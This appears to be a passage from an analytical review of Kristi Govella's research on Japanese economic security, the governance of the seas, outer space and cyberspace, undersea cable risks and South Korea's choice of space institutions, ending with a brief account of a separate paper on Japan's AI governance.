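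Lichfield and Govella disagree less than it seems, because he mainly describes new laws and offices for defending Japan's own economy, while she describes tools that Japan uses abroad, some of which are very old. Still, his claim that the two fields were separate is too strong. Japan had treated energy supply as a security matter for decades and had brought that view to APEC in 1989.

His title also understates how much industrial promotion remains. One of the largest measures he describes is a 1 trillion yen (about $6.9 billion) subsidy for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build a factory on the island of Kyushu. The economy ministry now sorts industries into three groups: those where Japan has an advantage to keep, those where it depends too much on foreigners, and those where new technology could leave it behind. Advanced chips belong to the last group. Paying a company to build a factory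 is classic industrial policy, even if officials now justify it on security grounds.

### Three aims under one name

"Economic security" can therefore refer to quite different policies. Govella addresses this problem in *Japan-ROK-U.S. Trilateral Engagement on Economic Security*, a short essay published in January 2025 in *Pathways for U.S.-ROK-Japan Cooperation* (Choi, Draudt-Véjares and colleagues, 2025), a collection on relations among the United States, South Korea and Japan. According to the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Professor Kristi Govella publishes new essay*, she finds promising similarities in the three countries' policies but no agreement on what economic security means. Each government combines three overlapping aims in its own way: resilience, competitiveness and protection. Roughly, a resilient economy can withstand a cut in supplies, a competitive one can keep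 up with rivals in important industries, and a protected one keeps sensitive technology and assets from rivals.

Lichfield reports that the United States wanted a joint arrangement on export controls for chip-making equipment with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, and that in 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment. Japan's controls serve as protection by making it harder for Chinese companies to produce advanced chips.

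The controls could help or hurt Japan's competitiveness. They may slow Chinese chipmakers, but they cost Japanese equipment companies sales in one of their largest markets and give Chinese customers a strong reason to develop domestic suppliers. The policy probably harms Japan's resilience in the short run, since Japan still needs Chinese minerals and China has already shown that it will withhold them.

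A government that cares mostly about protection will accept those costs more readily than one that cares about resilience. South Korea has a further difficulty because Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory chip makers, have factories in China that need imported equipment. All three governments can sign a statement supporting economic security and still disagree about whether to allow the export of a particular machine.

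## The route to technology governance through the seas, outer space and cyberspace

Govella came to technology governance by studying the global commons, which *Governing the Global Commons* (Govella, Bradford and colleagues, 2022) defines as domains beyond the sovereign jurisdiction of any single state but open to all states. International law recognises four global commons: the high seas, outer space, the atmosphere and Antarctica. Govella works on the first two and adds cyberspace, though she acknowledges that governments disagree about whether it counts as one.

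### How technology crowds a commons

Govella (2019) begins *Technology and Tensions in the Global Commons* by noting that for most of history nobody claimed these domains, mainly because nobody had the technology to reach and use them. When the technology arrived, high costs and government controls limited most of it to a few powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore operate across much of the planet and credibly threaten to shut others out, which became the military basis of its dominance. It also led at first in cyberspace because it had pioneered the technology.

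Then the technology spread, especially after the Cold War. Some countries developed their own and many bought it abroad, and as industry globalised, even disruptive military equipment became easier to obtain. China's growing activity pushed Japan and India to speed up their own programmes, and smaller countries became more active too. In Govella's account, the United States is still the strongest power in the commons, but many more countries now operate there, and the domains are harder to manage. She argues that whether tension prevails depends on whether states create and strengthen regimes, the rules, norms and institutions that govern an area of international affairs.

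This account fits outer space best. By late 2022, 72 countries had space agencies and 14 could launch into orbit. It fits the oceans less well, because people were sailing them long before modern states existed. The Romans declared the seas common to all humankind in the second century, and in 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that no nation could own them. The pressure to divide them up came in the middle of the twentieth century, once governments realised that the fish could run out. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, recognises exclusive economic zones, in which coastal states control the resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. These zones cover about 36 per cent of the world's oceans. Better technology can therefore also reduce the area held in common, by making its resources worth claiming.

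It is also unclear how much of the tension comes from crowding. Outer space was already tense during the Cold War, when it had two main users. By 2022, only the United States, Russia, China and India had shown that they could destroy satellites with missiles. China's 2007 test produced 3,537 pieces of debris, and Russia's 2021 test produced about 1,500. Rivalry among a few large powers would explain these tests even if no other country had a space agency. Crowding better explains the traffic problem. About 4,800 active satellites were in orbit in 2022, forecasters expected another 25,000 by 2030, and no authority directs them.

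### China's mixed strategy

Govella's 2021 article, *China's Challenge to the Global Commons*, argues that China has been selective in challenging international rules, whereas scholars often predict that a rising power will try to remake the international order. China complies with existing rules where they benefit it, and turns to contestation or subversion where they get in its way. Contestation roughly means openly disputing what a rule means or whether it applies. Subversion means weakening a rule in practice without openly rejecting it, often through "gray zone" tactics, which are hostile acts below the level of war.

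The 2022 volume has examples of both contestation and subversion. China contests the law of the sea by claiming a right to regulate foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, while the United States, Japan and most parties to the convention say that coastal states have no such right. But the Chinese navy has operated without permission in the American zones around Guam and Hawaii, which is lawful only if the American reading is correct. China has also built artificial islands in disputed waters, which is closer to subversion. In cyberspace, it promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders, and its "Great Firewall" gives other governments a model to copy.

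The 2021 article attributes the difference between the two domains to how mature their rules are. The law of the sea is old and detailed, so China disputes particular rules in places where it wants control. The rules for cyberspace are so new that China can dispute whether it is a commons at all.

This account of China's behaviour is persuasive, but much of it would also describe other large states. The United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention, although its policy is to act consistently with it. China opted out of compulsory dispute settlement in 2006 and refused to accept a tribunal's 2016 ruling for the Philippines on the South China Sea. Australia, France and the United Kingdom had also excluded or limited compulsory settlement when they signed. Even Japan is on the US Defense Department's list of 26 countries with excessive maritime claims, and in 2021 the US Navy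 sailed near the Tsushima Strait to challenge one of them. Selective compliance is fairly common, and China probably differs more in the scale of its claims and its willingness to use force to back them.

### What Govella asks of the United States and Japan

Govella wrote the long opening paper of the 2022 volume, and American and Japanese specialists contributed six short policy briefs. Her paper draws on interviews, official documents, academic research and a workshop that the German Marshall Fund held in May 2022. The wider aim of the fund's project, according to its *US-Europe-Asia Cooperation in the Global Commons*, was to build coalitions across the United States, Europe and Asia.

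She takes her definition of a regime from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. It has four parts: principles, norms, rules and procedures for making decisions. At sea, for example, freedom of navigation is a norm, the right of "innocent passage" through another state's coastal waters is a rule, and the tribunals that settle disputes are part of the procedures. The three domains have reached different stages:

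| Domain | Main rules in 2022 | What states disagree about | Main task for the United States and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seas | The Law of the Sea convention | How to interpret and enforce existing rules | Win wider support for them |
| Outer space | Five treaties, in force from between 1967 and 1984 | Matters the treaties leave open, such as debris, mining and most weapons | Fill the gaps with new norms |
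| Cyberspace | No comprehensive treaty, but voluntary norms and a convention on cybercrime | Basic principles, including how open the internet should be | Build agreement on those principles |

Govella wants the United States and Japan to divide the work according to what each can do. The United States is not a party to the Law of the Sea convention, so it cannot press for changes from within. Japan can, and she suggests it support extending the convention's ban on transporting slaves to cover modern slavery and human trafficking. Japan says that constitutional and political limits keep it from joining American naval operations against excessive maritime claims, but it can publicly endorse the operations.

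The main gap in space governance is that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, doesn't address weapons that destroy satellites. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and Canada, New Zealand, Japan and Germany soon did the same. Debris is hard to clean up because states have not agreed on what counts as debris or who may remove it, and because a spacecraft that can remove a dead satellite could also threaten a working one.

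For cyberspace, she recommends building on "Data Free Flow with Trust", a principle that Shinzo Abe proposed and the G20 endorsed in 2019. It calls for rules that let data cross borders while protecting sensitive information. Japan had already had to balance these aims when it revised its privacy law. She admits that "trust" is hard to turn into working rules.

She also separates disputes over access from disputes over resources. This is useful because fishing, unlike shipping, depletes what is shared, and rules that keep sea lanes open do not prevent overfishing. Fleets were fishing about a third of commercial stocks at unsustainable rates. According to the University of Hawaii at Manoa, her 2023 article on the South China Sea treats overfishing there as a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user gains by taking more until everyone loses. She attributes the overfishing to a mix of political,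 economic and security motives.

The advice has two weaknesses. First, it lists eighteen areas for American and Japanese leadership, from green shipping to propaganda, without ranking them, so a government with limited time would not know where to begin. Second, the most concrete progress Govella reports in space is voluntary, though she warns that voluntary arrangements may fail in a crisis. Examples include the promise on missile tests and the Artemis Accords, principles for exploring the Moon that 21 countries had signed by late 2022. Under the accords, extracting resources in space does not in itself amount to a national claim of ownership, which goes further than the 1967 treaty. Govella would prefer stronger institutions, but with the major powers divided over the future of space governance, small coalitions may be all that is available.

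In 2022 Govella contrasted Japan's defensive approach to cyberattacks with the American practice of disrupting attackers at the source, and noted reports that Tokyo might change course. Japan has since moved closer to the American approach. In May 2025 the Diet passed a law on "active cyber defence", which is due to take full effect by November 2027. The law gives the police and the Self-Defense Forces more power to act against attackers and allows monitoring of internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders.

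### Is cyberspace a commons?

CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025) questions, in its paper on cyberspace, whether cyberspace belongs among the commons. The paper argues that people once regarded it as an open frontier, but that it is far more centralised than many of them believed. Eight providers generate 65 per cent of all internet traffic, and democracies, authoritarian states and big technology companies compete to shape cyberspace.

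Govella had already conceded part of this in 2022, when she wrote that the internet's networks and equipment, unlike the high seas, are located inside particular states and subject to their laws. She was thinking mostly of governments that want to enclose the internet, and the CSIS paper adds that private companies can concentrate it without a government order. The 65 per cent figure doesn't settle the question, because generating a lot of video traffic doesn't by itself let a company decide who may go online.

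The CSIS paper also keeps part of the older idea by calling on states to protect the "public core" of the internet. The Leiden University scholar Dennis Broeders uses this term for shared parts such as the domain name system, the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables. A reasonable compromise is to treat the shared protocols as something like a commons and the equipment as property. Governments then need rules to keep the protocols open and separate rules for dealing with the owners of the equipment.

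### Undersea cables

Govella (2025) reports in *Undersea Cables, Geoeconomics, and Security in the Indo-Pacific* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft buy about 66 per cent of the available capacity on undersea cables. The article introduces a special issue of *Marine Policy* that grew out of an October 2023 conference in Honolulu, which the University of Hawaiʻi's Center for Indo-Pacific Affairs held with Keio University and Khalifa University.

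More than 95 per cent of global internet traffic and about $10 trillion in financial transactions a day travel through undersea cables. A deep-water cable is only about 17 millimetres thick and often lies exposed on the seabed. Together, the cables have 150 to 200 faults a year.

Govella sorts the risks by source and frequency:

| Source | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Abrasion by currents, damage by wildlife | Earthquakes, tsunamis, mudslides, cyclones, volcanic eruptions |
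| Human | Fishing, ship anchors, dredging | Espionage, sabotage |

Most cable faults are accidents. From 1986 to 2023, fishing caused 50.3 per cent of them and anchors 22.1 per cent. Natural disasters are rarer but can do more harm. After a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's cables in January 2022, restoring the international connection took five weeks and repairing the domestic one took 18 months. Sabotage is hard to prove. Chinese vessels damaged both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands in February 2023, and some observers suspected a deliberate blockade, but nobody found evidence that Beijing had ordered it. The CSIS paper states as fact that a cargo ship sabotaged a Taiwanese cable in January 2025, while Govella more cautiously counts the damage near Taiwan that month among the suspected cases.

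She mainly argues that the basic risks have changed little, but governments have come to see them differently. She calls this securitisation, the process of persuading an audience that a threat to something is grave enough to justify extraordinary measures. Rivalry between the United States and China drove much of it, but cable companies contributed too. They had long kept their networks obscure for safety, then decided that they needed governments to notice and protect them. Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and the United States have largely accepted the security argument. Many governments in Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands mainly want more cables, whoever builds them, and some people in the region worry about American surveillance as well as Chinese.

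The fault figures support her only in part. They pool 37 years of data, so a recent rise in sabotage would barely show, and they end before the suspected attacks of late 2024 and early 2025. They also miss espionage that leaves the cable working. Frequency is a poor guide to harm, since cutting several cables at the start of a war could matter more than years of anchor damage. The figures do show that most faults have causes other than sabotage, which a government worried only about saboteurs would miss.

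The new view of the risk, accurate or not, has already changed where the cables go. A consortium planning a line from Singapore to France received a much cheaper bid from the Chinese company HMN Tech, but chose the American firm SubCom after Washington threatened sanctions. Between 2020 and 2023, US officials helped cancel four cables that would have linked the United States with Hong Kong. By September 2024, the Quad countries had committed more than $140 million to cables in the Pacific. When Govella finished the article in mid-2025, no new international cable was due to connect to China after that year.

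Measures that reduce one risk to undersea cables can increase another. Companies usually lay cables together along well-known routes so that ships can avoid them, but this also makes the cables easier for saboteurs to find. Avoiding Chinese suppliers and landing points may reduce the risk of spying, but it can leave fewer alternative routes for traffic when a cable breaks.

Govella recommends a "whole life cycle" approach to undersea cables, which gives as much attention to permits, protection and repair as to construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay and repair cables, and most are ageing. Waiting for Chinese permits has delayed some repairs in the South China Sea by months. In Southeast Asia, only Vietnam and Thailand have laws that explicitly make it a crime to damage cables deliberately in their own waters. Govella also wants governments to secure the landing stations where cables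 come ashore, since these are on national territory and no one disputes who is responsible for them. Most of these measures would help against both accidental anchor damage and sabotage, so governments could adopt them without first agreeing on which is the greater threat.

### South Korea's choice of space institutions

In her 2019 argument, Govella relied on regimes to contain tension. Her later work on space shows that rivals also build institutions to compete. In *South Korea's Engagement in Asian Regional Outer Space Institutions* (2025), she examines why South Korea joined a Japanese-led body but not a Chinese-led one.

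The Asia-Pacific Regional Space Agency Forum, which Japan has led since 1993, is an informal body in which companies and universities can take part alongside governments without making any commitments. Organisations from 52 countries and regions had participated by 2019. The Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization, which China set up in 2008, has eight member states, membership fees and compulsory activities. The two bodies share some participants but rarely deal with each other.

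She attributes South Korea's choice to economics, security and the design of the institutions. The Chinese-led organisation offered little economic benefit, because most of its members were developing countries that relied on Chinese support. Joining it would also have caused trouble with the United States, South Korea's ally. In the Japanese-led forum, South Korea could make contacts and present its achievements at almost no cost.

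Since all three factors counted against the Chinese-led organisation, its case alone cannot show which mattered most. South Korea took part in an earlier, informal Chinese-led scheme from 1992 to 2003 and hosted one of its conferences, but declined to sign when the scheme became a formal organisation in 2005. This suggests that design mattered. But American pressure was already strong. South Korea signed an agreement in 2001 to launch a satellite on a Chinese rocket, and Washington blocked it because the satellite contained American parts. In 2007 South Korea had to leave a joint satellite programme with China for the same reason. South Korea therefore had less freedom to choose than a comparison of the institutions' features would suggest.

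Two smaller bodies run training courses in space science, one led by India and the other by China. South Korea helps govern the Indian-led centre but sent only two people to its postgraduate courses in 25 years, while North Korea sent 34. South Korea has sent nobody to the Chinese-led one. Govella thinks South Korea may turn increasingly to small groups that include the United States, such as three-way talks with Washington and Tokyo.

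### Artificial intelligence

Govella does not appear to have published any article or paper devoted to artificial intelligence. Her introduction to the 2022 volume lists AI among the topics to be covered under cyberspace, but the paper has no section on it, and AI is not among her eighteen areas for joint leadership. She comes closest in a passage on governments that have followed China in adopting censorship and automated surveillance. Her 2025 articles on cables and South Korea's space diplomacy do not discuss AI, and her known podcasts and press comments from 2026 are on other subjects. Her CSIS agenda includes critical and emerging technologies, a category that usually includes AI, so she may yet write about it.

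Tagui Ichikawa, not Govella, wrote *Japan's AI Governance Strategy*, a Japan Chair paper on AI. Ichikawa presented it at a CSIS event on 19 March 2025, shortly before the centre announced Govella's appointment, and CSIS published it that June. Ichikawa argues that Japan prefers "soft law", or voluntary guidelines for companies, because it puts innovation first and its public worries less about future AI than Western publics do. Abroad, Japan tries to make different countries' rules compatible because it lacks the power to set global standards. The AI Act that the Diet passed in May 2025 continues this approach and adds no new penalties for companies, but Ichikawa warns that the government has too few officials who understand the technology to carry it out.
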